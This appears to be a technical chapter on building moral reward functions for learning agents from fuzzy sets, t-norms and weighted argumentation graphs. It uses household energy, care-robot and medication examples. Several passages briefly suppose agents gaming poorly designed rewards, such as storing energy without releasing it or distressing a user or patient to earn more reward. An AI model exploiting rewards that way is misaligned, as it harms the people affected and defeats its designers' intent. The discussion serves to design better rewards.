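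In the additive model, a factor counts as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. The model multiplies each of these values by its weight and adds the results, and the decision is to act if the total is above zero. With weights w₁ and w₂, the total is w₁ − w₂ when only the first factor is present and w₂ − w₁ when only the second is. These totals are the same number with opposite signs, so they can't both be above zero, as the shop case requires. Using equal weights and also acting on a total of exactly zero fixes the shop case, but the pub case then fails because it requires both totals to be below zero.

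Defenders of addition can reply that the beans may matter only because they serve some ultimate reason, and that ultimate reasons do add up. Keeling answers with examples involving honesty and justice, which are plausible candidates for ultimate reasons. A witness should testify against a plotter only if the testimony is both honest and just, whereas either consideration alone is enough reason to tell a friend that an exam office swapped your marks. Vague weights don't help either. Keeling replaces each weight with a range and derives the same dilemma.

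A more promising repair is to count absent factors as 0 and add a constant, or bias, to the total. With a bias of −1, two factors of weight 0.8 each give −0.2 alone and 0.6 together, so both are needed. Two factors of weight 1.5 each give 0.5 alone, so either is enough. Keeling accepts that biases avoid the problem but objects that the constant acts as an extra reason, one that corresponds to nothing in our deliberation. AJAR's always-true pro "bias" is open to the same objection. The objection seems less damaging for a designer than for a philosopher, since a designer can declare that buying energy requires reasons with a total weight above 1, although the designer must then set and explain another parameter.

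A reward that uses the total itself, with no threshold for acting, avoids Keeling's dilemma, but each factor's contribution still doesn't depend on the other factors. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown mentions a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of limited use apart. Similarly, storing energy at noon may help the neighbourhood only if the household releases it in the evening. An additive reward with equal weights would give half the bonus for storing alone, and an agent might learn to do only that. The designer could instead reward only the combination, or let "the agent released nothing" attack "the agent stored energy".

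### Stating the scale

Before using a moral degree in a reward, the designer should be able to state what the number measures, whether it gives only an order or also meaningful distances, and what zero and a difference of 0.1 mean. A ranking of actions from bad to good is not enough for reinforcement learning, because the agent adds up its rewards. Apart from discounting, it treats ten gains of 0.1 as equal to one gain of 1, whether or not the designer intended that. Hurka thinks people can make at least rough comparisons of this kind, for example that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty to keep a promise.

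A degree of zero could mean that a word does not apply at all, that an act is neutral, or that it is as bad as possible. For seriousness, zero should mean "not wrong", because otherwise multiplying by a probability gives the wrong expected seriousness. A zero can also have a clear meaning without marking an important boundary. Norcross puts the zero of well-being at experience that is no better or worse than none, but thinks that making a slightly good world spectacularly good matters far more than making a slightly bad world slightly good.

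For the household, a complete statement could be: "The number is the degree to which consumption is excessive. It is 0 up to 10 percent above the average, then rises by 0.1 for every two percentage points until it reaches 1 at 30 percent, where it stays." Reducing consumption from 20 percent above the average to 12 percent then lowers the degree from 0.5 to 0.1, and anyone who thinks 30 percent is too lenient can dispute that number. If the degree measures seriousness, the statement needs a comparison instead, such as "0.1 is as bad as leaving one household without heating for an hour". A designer who can't write a statement of either kind has only a ranking, and should not average it with anything.

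## Grading moral judgements with fuzzy sets and rules

The statement that a household's consumption is "excessive to degree 0.5" already belongs to fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed in the 1960s. Things belong to a fuzzy set by degrees, and a membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, for each measured value. To get a reward from such degrees, a designer goes through five steps:

1. Choose the vague terms that the judgement needs, such as "fair use".
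2. Draw a membership function for each term.
3. Write if-then rules that use the terms.
4. Combine the conditions in each rule with a t-norm, a fuzzy version of "and", to find the degree to which the rule applies.
5. Defuzzify, which means merging the outputs of the rules into one number.

A careless choice at any step can bring back the flat regions that the designer wanted to remove.

### Fair use as a matter of degree

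Suppose the designer counts use as fair to degree 1 up to 10 percent above the average and to degree 0 from 30 percent, with a straight line in between. If x is the percentage above the average, then:

fair(x) = max(0, min(1, (30 − x) / 20))

Each degree of fairness is 1 minus the degree of excess. The graph is the right-hand side of a trapezoid, the shape that Dyoub and Lisi (2024), in *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, chose for a care robot. A full trapezoid has four corners, a, b, c and d. The degree rises from 0 at a to 1 at b, stays there until c, and falls back to 0 at d:

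trapezoid(x) = max(0, min((x − a)/(b − a), 1, (d − x)/(d − c)))

A designer needs both sides for a term like "comfortable temperature", because a room can be too cold or too hot. For fair use, only c = 10 and d = 30 matter.

| Use above average | Ten percent rule | Fair use, straight line | Fair use, curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 35% | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 12% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
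| 10% or less | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Going from 20 to 12 percent now earns the household 0.4, but going from 40 to 35 percent still earns it nothing, because the membership function is flat above 30 percent. An agent that starts training in that region gets no more guidance from the membership function than from the rule.

The designer could stretch the line so that it reaches 0 at 60 percent. Going from 40 to 35 percent would then raise the degree from 0.4 to 0.5, but going from 20 to 12 percent would raise it only from 0.8 to 0.96. Using 35 percent more than the average would also count as half fair, which the neighbours may not accept.

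A curve needs no end point. Zadeh's membership function for "young", which *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) also uses, equals 1 up to age 25 and 1/(1 + ((age − 25)/5)²) after that. A 30-year-old is young to degree 0.5 and a 40-year-old to degree 0.1. The last column of the table adapts this to fair use, with 1/(1 + ((x − 10)/10)²) beyond 10 percent. The curve never reaches 0, so 35 percent scores better than 40, though only by 0.04. It is also shallower just above the limit, where going from 12 to 10 percent raises the score by 0.04, compared with 0.1 on the straight line.

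Since the degree can fall by at most 1 over the whole range, making the function steeper in one place makes it shallower somewhere else. A designer should put the steep part where agents are likely to be while they learn, as long as people still recognise the result as a description of fair use.

### Two rules for the household

The judge could use fair(x) alone as the reward, but it needs rules when a judgement depends on more than one vague term. For example, "low purchases" could describe how much a household buys from the national grid. Its degree is 1 up to 100 watt-hours, LAJIMA's old threshold, and again falls in a straight line, to 0 at 1,100 and above. A household that cuts its purchases from 2,000 watt-hours to 200 raises its degree from 0 to 0.9, whereas LAJIMA labelled both amounts immoral.

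Two rules are enough for a small judge:

- If use is fair and purchases are low, the behaviour scores 1.
- If use is not fair or purchases are not low, the behaviour scores 0.

In fuzzy logic, "not" usually means 1 minus the degree. If "and" is the minimum of two degrees, the matching "or" is the maximum. Take a household that uses 20 percent more than the average and buys 800 watt-hours. Its use is fair to degree 0.5 and its purchases are low to degree 0.3. The first rule applies to degree min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3, and the second to degree max(0.5, 0.7) = 0.7.

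A simple way to defuzzify is to average the rules' scores, weighting each by the degree to which its rule applies. Here that gives (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0)/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3.

Without the second rule, the average would have only one term, and the degree would cancel out. The household would score (0.3 × 1)/0.3 = 1, and it would still score 1 if the first rule applied only to degree 0.01. Whenever only one rule applies, a weighted average returns that rule's score, whatever the degree. If no rule applies, the formula divides zero by zero. A designer therefore needs rules that overlap, so that a change in behaviour shifts weight from one rule to another.

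In this small judge, the second rule is the exact opposite of the first, so the two degrees add up to 1 and the reward equals the degree of the first rule. Wherever the "and" is flat, the reward is therefore flat too.

### Which improvements each "and" hides

A t-norm is any function that combines two degrees and meets four conditions. The order of the degrees makes no difference, and neither does their grouping when there are three or more. Raising a degree never lowers the result. Combining a degree with 1 leaves it unchanged. The best known of the many t-norms are the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz t-norm, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. The table applies these three to the household as it stands, after it cuts its use to 12 percent above the average, and after it instead cuts its purchases to 400 watt-hours.

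| "And" | Formula | Now (0.5 and 0.3) | Less use (0.9 and 0.3) | Lower purchases (0.5 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(a, b) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Product | a × b | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, studied these functions in neural networks that learn to satisfy logical formulas by following the formulas' derivatives, which show how much the result changes when one input changes slightly. Their results also matter for rewards, because a function whose derivative is zero over a whole range is flat there and gives no signal to a network or to an agent exploring that range.

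The minimum rises only when the worst condition improves. The household's purchases are its worst condition, so it gets no credit for using less energy, however much it saves. If both degrees were 0.3, improving only one would also bring no credit. An improvement in the worst condition counts in full until another condition becomes the worst.

The minimum can also make learning unstable, because a tiny change in the inputs may switch the signal from one condition to another. Van Krieken and colleagues tested a formula whose two parts pull the same input in opposite directions. When they followed the minimum's signal, they reached the best solution from only 88.8 percent of random starting points.

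Łukasiewicz's function returns 0 unless the two degrees add up to more than 1. If the household cut its use from 20 to 16 percent above the average, its fair-use degree would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, but the result would still be 0 because 0.7 + 0.3 is only 1. Half of all possible pairs of degrees give 0. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that with n conditions, the function responds to changes on only 1/n! of the possible combinations, which is one in six for three conditions and one in 24 for four. A judge with several conditions would therefore give most untrained agents a constant 0.

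The product rises when either condition improves, as long as the other is above 0, but the gain is scaled by the other condition's degree. With the other condition at 0.3, raising fair use by 0.4 adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The authors consider this a poor way to learn, since the signal is weakest when both conditions are far from satisfied. The problem grows with the number of conditions. With five conditions at 0.5 each, raising one to 0.9 moves the product only from 0.031 to 0.056.

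Taking the logarithm of the product removes this scaling. Raising one degree from 0.5 to 0.9 then adds about 0.59 to the score, whatever the other degrees are. *logLTN* (2023) develops a fuzzy logic that works in logarithms throughout. But a designer who used this score as a reward would have to set a floor, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. An already good household would also learn little from a score like −1.31.

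Every t-norm returns 0 when one condition has a degree of 0, so a household that buys 1,100 watt-hours or more gets no reward for fairer use. The flat end of one membership function therefore makes the reward flat in all the other conditions too. This is a stronger reason to use a curve than the small difference between 35 and 40 percent.

One compromise is Yager's family of t-norms, whose parameter p moves it from Łukasiewicz's function at p = 1 towards the minimum as p grows. With p = 2, cutting use raises the household's score from 0.14 to 0.29, and only about a fifth of all pairs lie in the flat region. Another is to remove the cut-off from Łukasiewicz's function and rescale it, which gives the ordinary average. The household's score would then rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and every improvement would count equally. But the average no longer means "and", since a household with perfectly fair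 use and the heaviest purchases would score 0.5.

### Evidence from learning systems

Most comparisons favour the product. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) presented a program that learns logical rules from examples. On 20 symbolic problems, the product consistently did better than the minimum and Łukasiewicz's function, which the paper attributes to the product sending a learning signal to both conditions. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the same weaknesses: the minimum gives a signal to only one condition, Łukasiewicz's function gives none below its cut-off, and the product's signal fades as degrees approach 0.

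The most relevant work for rewards is *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020), which studies signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements such as "visit both regions every four seconds". STL's standard score measures how strongly a robot meets or violates a requirement. When "and" joins several requirements, the combined score is the lowest of their individual scores. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still gives this definition.

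The minimum depends only on the worst condition, so progress on the others doesn't raise it. Varnai and Dimarogonas called this the shadowing problem. They wanted an "and" with a property they called shadow-lifting, which means that when all the conditions have the same score, improving any one of them raises the result.

They also proved that no "and" can be shadow-lifting, idempotent and associative at once. Idempotent means that combining a score with itself returns the same score, and associative means that the grouping doesn't affect the result. For example, suppose one set of three conditions scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and another scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Associativity allows the equal scores to be combined first, and idempotence leaves their value unchanged. Both sets therefore reduce to "0.5 and 0.6" and get the same result, although the second set is better.

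The minimum lacks shadow-lifting but has the other two properties. The product is not idempotent, so two conditions at 0.8 produce 0.64, and ten at 0.9 produce 0.35. A designer who splits one condition into two similar ones would therefore lower the reward for the same behaviour.

Varnai and Dimarogonas defined a non-associative "and" and tested it on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two nearby regions, running a reinforcement learning algorithm 25 times for each setting. Among the successful runs, those with the new "and" met the requirement 20 to 25 percent sooner than those with the minimum. But when the robot received no initial guidance, only 60 percent of runs with the new "and" found a feasible solution, compared with 84 percent for the minimum. With even weak guidance, both succeeded every time. An older alternative based on averages succeeded in only 48 percent of runs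 without guidance and 28 percent with weak guidance. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that it gave too much reward for partial progress and so led the robot towards a route it could not complete in time.

Showing more improvements sped up learning in this task but could also lead the robot the wrong way. The experiment used only one simple task and did not test the product.

Their new "and" would also be risky as a moral reward, because raising the score for one condition can lower the combined score. With their settings, scores of 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.324, but 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.301, so an agent could lose reward for becoming fairer. They show that any "and" with all the properties they wanted has this problem. T-norms don't have it, because by definition a t-norm never falls when one of its inputs rises.

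Later work has confirmed that shadow-lifting is rare among fuzzy operators. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) identifies the product as the only t-norm that has it. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compared several of these logics using a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They also supplied steps missing from earlier proofs about shadow-lifting.

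However, the property does not guarantee good results. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to keep their answer when an image changes slightly, then checked them with a formal verification tool. Training with any of four fuzzy logics, including the product, gave a verified success rate of 0 percent, the same as training without logic. Training with their own logic reached 46 percent on images of handwritten digits. These networks learned from labelled images and followed derivatives, so the result is weak evidence about agents that learn from rewards.

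For the household, the product seems the best starting point, because it shows both kinds of improvement and never penalises either. The minimum suits a designer who wants a serious failing to block credit for anything else. Łukasiewicz's function is hard to justify in a reward, at least with more than two conditions.

### A care robot and the curtains

Assadi and Inverardi's system combines these steps to make a moral decision. They reviewed earlier uses of fuzzy logic in machine ethics and found that most were conceptual or stopped at assessing risk. In their own example, the system uses the calculation to choose an action. A robot in a nursing home receives a request to open the curtains. The robot opens them if the user is dressed. If the user is undressed, it keeps them closed to protect the user's privacy, unless the user is highly distressed.

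"Dressed" and "highly distressed" are both vague. For "dressed", the user gives each kind of clothing a degree. In the example, a dress counts as 1, sleepwear as 0.8, trousers or a skirt as 0.5, a top as 0.4, and socks or a hat as about 0.1. Degrees for different kinds are added together, but only the highest degree within each kind counts, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. The user counts as dressed if the total is at least 0.8. A top and trousers come to 0.9, which is enough, but one sock and a hat come to only 0.23.

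The robot then replaces the total with 1 or 0, so it treats a user at 0.79 the same as a user wearing nothing. The written formula and the algorithm also give different totals in some cases, because the algorithm adds only distinct values. If a user rated tops and trousers at 0.45 each and wore both, the formula would give 0.9 and the algorithm 0.45. The robot would open the curtains under the formula but not under the algorithm.

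The robot estimates distress from the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each measure has three labels, such as low, medium and high, with overlapping membership functions. Each combination of labels has a rule that assigns low, medium or high distress. For example, if the user is old and the other three readings are high, distress is high. Assadi and Inverardi combine the four conditions by taking the minimum of their degrees. If the user is old to degree 0.9, and blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature are high to degrees 0.7, 0.6 and 0.45, the rule applies to degree 0.45. Lowering the blood pressure degree to 0.5 would not change this result.

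They then give low, medium and high distress the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and take a weighted average over all the rules:

distress = Σ (degree of rule × value of its conclusion) / Σ (degree of rule)

The example ends with a score of 0.635. The paper omits the arithmetic, but the score could come from a medium rule applying to degree 0.55 and a high rule applying to degree 0.45, since 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635. The score is above the 0.6 threshold for "highly distressed", so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

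The threshold of 0.6 is questionable. Assadi and Inverardi justify it by saying that high distress dominates above that point. Under their formula, if only medium and high rules apply, high distress outweighs medium distress only above 0.65, halfway between their values of 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.635, medium distress still has 55 percent of the weight. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot would have left the curtains closed for the same user. Their explanation relies on a drawing in which each conclusion covers an area, and the name of their method, "centre of gravity", usually refers to the centre of such an area, but their formula uses a single value for each conclusion.

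A weighted average also cannot go beyond the values it averages, so the robot's score always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, even for a user in extreme distress or complete calm. This does no harm if the robot only compares the score with a threshold. It could matter in a reward that combines the score with others that use the full range from 0 to 1. The designer could rescale the score to that range by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6, which turns 0.635 into 0.725.

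The score also has flat regions inside that range. For a 40-year-old, any heart rate from 90 to 153 beats per minute is fully "medium", so a change from 95 to 150 would not affect the score. These limits match a common exercise guideline, 50 to 85 percent of a maximum of 180, so they seem a poor guide to the distress of someone resting in bed.

The final decision then discards the rules' gradation. Scores of 0.61 and 0.79 both open the curtains, while 0.59 keeps them closed. That is reasonable for the action, since the example has no half-open curtains. But a learning agent rewarded only for the correct yes-or-no choice would get the same penalty for a narrow misjudgement as for ignoring a user in severe distress.

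A reward would have to use the score itself. For an undressed user, the designer could give 0 for keeping the curtains closed and the distress score minus 0.6 for opening them. Opening them would then give a reward of 0.035 at a score of 0.635, 0.19 at 0.79, and −0.3 at 0.3. The best action would still change at 0.6, and the size of the reward would show how much the choice mattered. However, a robot able to upset its user could get a larger reward by doing so before opening the curtains, so the designer would need a separate penalty for causing distress.

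### Scoring ethical risk

Dyoub and Lisi calculate only the risk of harm, which another part of the system can use to choose an action. In their example, the risk is physical harm to a patient who refuses medication. A doctor rates the severity of the patient's illness from 0 to 10, and the robot rates the patient's mental condition from 0 for very good to 10 for very bad. Trapezoidal functions convert each number into the degree to which each of five labels applies. The system then calculates a risk from 0 to 100 percent, which also has five labels, from very low to very high.

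Their rules use the Mamdani method, in which each conclusion is a shape instead of a single value. "High risk", for instance, is a trapezoid over part of the scale. If a rule applies to degree 0.4, the method cuts off the top of its shape at a height of 0.4. It then lays all the cut shapes over each other and finds the centre of the combined area, known as the centroid:

risk = Σ μ(x) · x / Σ μ(x)

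Here μ(x) is the height of the combined shape at risk level x. If the heights were 0.3 at 20 percent, 0.6 at 40 percent and 0.1 at 60 percent, the centroid would be 36 percent. In the paper's example, a severity of 3.5 and a mental condition of 2 give a risk of 35 percent, between low and medium. Nobody compared the output with what happened to real patients, so this figure does not mean that 35 in every 100 such patients would come to harm.

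The centroid shares some of the weaknesses of the weighted average. If only one rule applies and its shape is symmetrical, cutting the shape lower leaves the centre where it was, so the degree to which the rule applies again has no effect on the score. The score also cannot reach the ends of the scale if the shapes there have any width; for example, a rectangle from 80 to 100 percent has its centre at 90.

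The rules themselves can also make the score flat or move it in the wrong direction. For a patient with a medium illness, the risk is high whether the mental condition is average, bad or very bad. For a patient with a severe illness, the risk is very high when the mental condition is average, falls to high when it is bad, and returns to very high when it is very bad. Dyoub and Lisi give no reason for this dip, which looks like a mistake. If a designer rewarded the robot for reducing the risk, the robot could gain by letting a severely ill patient's mental condition go from average to bad. Smooth membership functions would not prevent this, because they would only make the dip gradual.

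The follow-up by Dyoub and Lisi (2025), *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, uses only three labels for each input, and its rules never lower the risk when either condition gets worse. It also adds a check of the rule base and a final set of rules that map the risk to an action, which is to accept the refusal if the risk is low, try again later if it is medium, and try again now if it is high. As with the curtains, a reward based only on the chosen action would lose most of the gradation.

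Each rule in this version has a certainty factor, which measures how confident the designers are in the rule. The system multiplies this factor by the lowest degree to which any of the rule's conditions holds. If the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, a rule with a certainty factor of 0.9 concludes that the risk is high to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This result mixes two of the readings of a moral degree, how far a description applies and how confident someone is. If the designers became fully certain of the rule, the degree would rise to 0.8 without any change in the patient. A designer who wants to use this number as a reward should leave out the certainty factors, or at least fix them before training starts, so that a change in the reward reflects a change in the situation.

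## Grading moral judgements with weighted argumentation

Exceptions are awkward to express in fuzzy rules. If a recent shortage excuses heavy energy use, the designer has to add a condition about shortages to every rule it affects. In an argumentation graph, the designer adds one argument that attacks the others. AJAR's graphs already work this way, but its judges can only accept or reject an argument.

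"Weighted argumentation" refers to two methods of adding numbers to such a graph. The first puts weights on the attacks and lets a judge ignore the lighter ones, but it still produces a set of accepted arguments. The second, gradual semantics, calculates a final strength for every argument. A designer who uses the first method can set dozens of weights and still get a reward that changes in steps.

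### Ignoring attacks within a budget

Dunne, Hunter and colleagues (2010), in *Weighted argument systems*, use two arguments about a house to introduce weights on attacks. One is that the family should buy the house because it is affordable, well located and large enough. The other is that they should not buy it because it has subsidence that would be too expensive to fix. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded extension contains neither.

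Both arguments are strong on their own, but subsidence is a much better objection to a good location than a good location is to subsidence. Dunne and colleagues therefore put the weights on the attacks rather than on the arguments. An attack's weight represents how reluctant one would be to disregard it.

The judge also has an inconsistency budget. It can discard attacks whose weights total no more than this budget, then look for an ordinary extension of the remaining graph. Suppose the attack from subsidence weighs 5 and the attack in the other direction weighs 1. With a budget of 0, the judge still accepts neither argument. With a budget of 1, it can discard the lighter attack and accept the argument against buying. It needs a budget of 5 to discard the heavier attack and accept the argument for buying. Solutions that need a smaller budget are better, so the family should not buy.

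Putting weights on attacks lets a designer settle one conflict by changing one number, without checking how the change affects the other conflicts those arguments are involved in. But the designer may have to set many more numbers. A graph with 13 arguments, like AJAR's affordability graph, needs 13 weights if they are on arguments and up to 169 if they are on attacks.

### A cycle of three arguments

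Budgets are most useful for graphs in which ordinary methods find no solution. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cycle in which a attacks b with weight 2, b attacks c with weight 1, and c attacks a with weight 4. Without a budget, this cycle has no stable extension (a conflict-free set of arguments that attacks every argument outside it).

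| Budget | Attacks the judge can now discard | New stable extension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | b on c | {b, c} |
| 2 | a on b | {a, b} |
| 4 | c on a | {a, c} |
| 7 | All three | {a, b, c} |

With a budget of 1, the judge discards the attack on c, so nothing attacks c any longer. Since c attacks a, the judge rejects a, which was the only attacker of b. That leaves b and c. Earlier solutions remain available as the budget grows, so with a budget of 4 the judge has three stable extensions to choose from. (With a budget of 3, Baldi and colleagues discard both lighter attacks and report {a, b}. This doesn't work, because neither a nor b then attacks c. The set is a solution at that budget only because the judge can discard the attack on b alone.)

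The list of solutions changes only at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 7. It also changes in steps if the budget is fixed and a weight varies. With a budget of 2, raising the weight of the attack on b from 1.2 to 1.9 has no effect, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 removes {a, b}. A reward that counted accepted arguments would therefore have flat regions and sudden drops, however precise the weights were.

In *Weighted Attacks in Argumentation Frameworks*, Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues (2012) argue that the interesting budget is the smallest one that gives a non-empty extension. The smallest budget needed to accept a particular argument could similarly provide some gradation. In the cycle, accepting b or c requires a budget of at least 1, and accepting a requires at least 2. If the weight of the attack on b fell from 2 to 1.6, the minimum budget for accepting a would also fall to 1.6. A designer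 could subtract this minimum budget from the reward.

But this measure depends only on the solution with the lowest total weight. Reducing the weight of the attack on a from 4 to 3 would not lower the measure for a. The minimum has the same weakness when used as a fuzzy "and". A simple search for the solution with the lowest total weight also has to consider all 2ⁿ groups of the n attacks, which is a lot of computation for a number that the agent needs after every action.

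Coste-Marquis and colleagues also use weights to make defence harder. In their version, a set of arguments defends a member only if its attacks on the attacker weigh at least as much as the attack on that member. If a attacks b with weight 2 and b attacks c with weight 3, then a no longer defends c.

In the household example, suppose "the agent used too much" attacks "the agent did not consume too much", with a weight equal to the degree of excess given by the fuzzy membership function. That weight is 0.1 when consumption is 12 percent above the average and 0.5 when it is 20 percent above. "The agent had been short of energy" attacks "the agent used too much" with weight 0.5. This defends the agent up to 20 percent but fails above it. The first attack's weight changes smoothly, but the judge converts it back into a verdict with a threshold at 20 percent.

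*A Novel Weighted Defence and Its Relaxation in Abstract Argumentation*, by Bistarelli, Rossi and Santini, makes the comparison stricter by adding up the weights of all an attacker's attacks on the set. If an attacker attacks two members with weight 2 each and the set attacks back with weight 3, Coste-Marquis and colleagues count both members as defended because 3 is more than the weight of each attack, while Bistarelli and colleagues count neither because 3 is less than the total of 4. They also let the designer relax the requirement by a fixed amount, but defence still depends on a threshold.

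### The medication dilemma

Baldi and colleagues apply budgets to the moral problem of a patient who refuses medication, which comes from Dyoub and Lisi's fuzzy system. Dyoub and Lisi also co-wrote the new paper, and their fuzzy system is meant to supply its weights.

The paper extends assumption-based argumentation, in which a program builds arguments by applying rules to assumptions. One argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of its assumptions. Here the assumptions are two ethical principles, respect for the patient's autonomy and beneficence (acting for the patient's good). Baldi and colleagues assign weights to the facts, giving 0.7 to the risk of physical harm and 0.9 to the patient's refusal, because the patient is very reluctant. They give the principles no weights of their own, to avoid ranking them in advance.

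The two principles conflict as follows:

- Beneficence and the risk support giving the medication. Because the patient refuses it, this goes against autonomy.
- Autonomy and the refusal support withholding the medication. Because there is a risk, this goes against beneficence.

An attack's weight is the lowest weight among the facts it relies on. Both attacks rely on both facts, so each weighs min(0.7, 0.9) = 0.7. Because the software handles only whole numbers, it uses a ten-point scale, on which each attack weighs 7.

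With a budget of 0, there are two stable solutions. One keeps beneficence and supports giving the medication, and the other keeps autonomy and supports withholding it. With a budget of 7, the judge can discard both attacks, because the budget in this version limits the weight of the heaviest discarded attack, not the total weight. The resulting solution keeps both principles, but it supports both giving the medication and withholding it. To break the tie, Baldi and colleagues compare the weights of the two actions, which are 7 for giving and 9 for withholding. They conclude that the system slightly recommends withholding, and leave the decision to a human.

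The argumentation has very little effect on this result. Each attack's weight is the lower of the same two numbers, so the two attacks always weigh the same and can never favour one principle. The recommendation comes from comparing 0.7 with 0.9. That comparison puts a degree of risk and a degree of reluctance on one scale, which in effect gives the two principles equal importance after all.

The recommendation also depends on an assumed risk. For a patient with a physical condition of 0.9 and a mental condition of 0.8, Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 0.7. Earlier in the same paper, they report that the fuzzy system rates the risk for a patient with these values at 95 percent. With a risk of 0.95, the recommendation would be to give the medication.

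A designer could get a reward from this model by leaving out the extensions and using the difference between the two weights. Giving the medication would then have a reward of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, or 0.05 if the risk were 0.95. This reward would vary with every change in risk or reluctance, whereas the conflict cost of 7 stays the same if the reluctance rises from 0.75 to 0.95. The designer could also keep the arguments and give them strengths instead of verdicts. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible by bringing gradual semantics to this kind of framework.

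### Calculating a final strength

In gradual semantics, each argument starts with a base weight from 0 to 1, and attacks reduce it. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues, in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks* (2017), extend an older formula called the h-categorizer:

final strength = base weight / (1 + sum of the attackers' final strengths)

An argument that nothing attacks keeps its base weight. For the household, let "the agent did not consume too much" be a pro with a base weight of 1. A second argument, "the agent used too much", attacks it and again has the degree of excess as its base weight. A third, "the agent had been short of energy", attacks the second and has a base weight of 0.5.

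| | 20% above average | 12% above average |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's base weight | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attacker's final strength | 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33 | 0.1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.07 |
| Pro's final strength | 1 / (1 + 0.33) = 0.75 | 1 / (1 + 0.07) = 0.94 |

The household gains 0.19 by going from 20 to 12 percent, a change that earned nothing under the original rule. Without its energy shortage, the pro would have a strength of 0.67 at 20 percent and 0.91 at 12. The shortage therefore still works as an excuse, and it counts for more at 20 percent, where there is more to excuse.

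The formula also works on graphs with cycles. The judge starts each argument's strength at its base weight, applies the formula to all the arguments, and repeats until the strengths settle. If two arguments with base weight 1 attack each other, their strengths go from 1 to 0.5, then 0.67, 0.6 and 0.625, and end at about 0.62. If one of them has a base weight of 0.5 instead, it ends at about 0.28 and the other at about 0.78. The grounded extension contains neither argument in either case. Amgoud and colleagues prove that the strengths always settle, and that only one set of strengths satisfies the formula.

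However, no attack can reduce a strength to zero. An attacker of strength 1 halves its target's strength, so one attacker can never push the household's pro below 0.5, even if the household uses ten times the average. Two attackers of strength 1 leave 0.33, and three leave 0.25. The penalty therefore shrinks with each further wrong. An agent would lose 0.5 for its first serious wrong, 0.17 for a second and 0.08 for a third.

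Excuses are also weaker than in AJAR, where a shortage completely cancels the attack on the pro. Under the h-categorizer, even a shortage with base weight 1 only halves the attacker's strength, which leaves the pro at 0.8 when the household uses 20 percent more than the average. Chaput's argument against hoarding energy to give it away is weaker too, because the gift would keep half its value.

Whether an attack should be able to destroy its target depends on the arguments. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*, contrast two cases. "Tweety is a bird, so it flies" loses all its force once we learn that Tweety is a penguin. But a friend's recommendation of a restaurant for its Mexican food keeps some force even if another friend replies that the food is much better elsewhere. The hoarding argument resembles the penguin case, because a gift of hoarded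 energy isn't the generosity the designer wanted to reward. The shortage is closer to the restaurant case if it only makes heavy use more understandable.

### Weights have to follow the facts

Gradual semantics alone would not solve the household's problem. The reward changed between 20 and 12 percent because the attacker's base weight changed. Suppose the designer instead gives the argument "the agent used too much" a fixed weight of 0.5 and a condition that is true above 10 percent, as in AJAR. With the shortage, the pro then has a strength of 0.75 at 12, 20 and 200 percent, and it jumps to 1 at 10 percent. The drop at the limit is smaller than before, but the flat regions are just as wide.

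If a graph has k arguments that are either present or absent and all the weights are fixed, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of arguments, so the reward can take at most 2ᵏ values whatever formula is used. Weights can spread these values out and help a judge distinguish a minor concern from a major one, but two actions that make the same conditions true still receive the same reward.

For the reward to vary within those regions, the weights have to vary with what the agent does, and fuzzy membership functions can provide this. The designer replaces the yes-or-no condition with a degree and multiplies it by a fixed importance:

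base weight = importance × degree to which the description applies

If fully excessive use is a reason of strength 0.8 against an action, use that is excessive to degree 0.5 is a reason of strength 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This multiplication assumes that a reason's strength grows in proportion to the degree of excess. A designer who thinks small excesses hardly matter can use a different curve.

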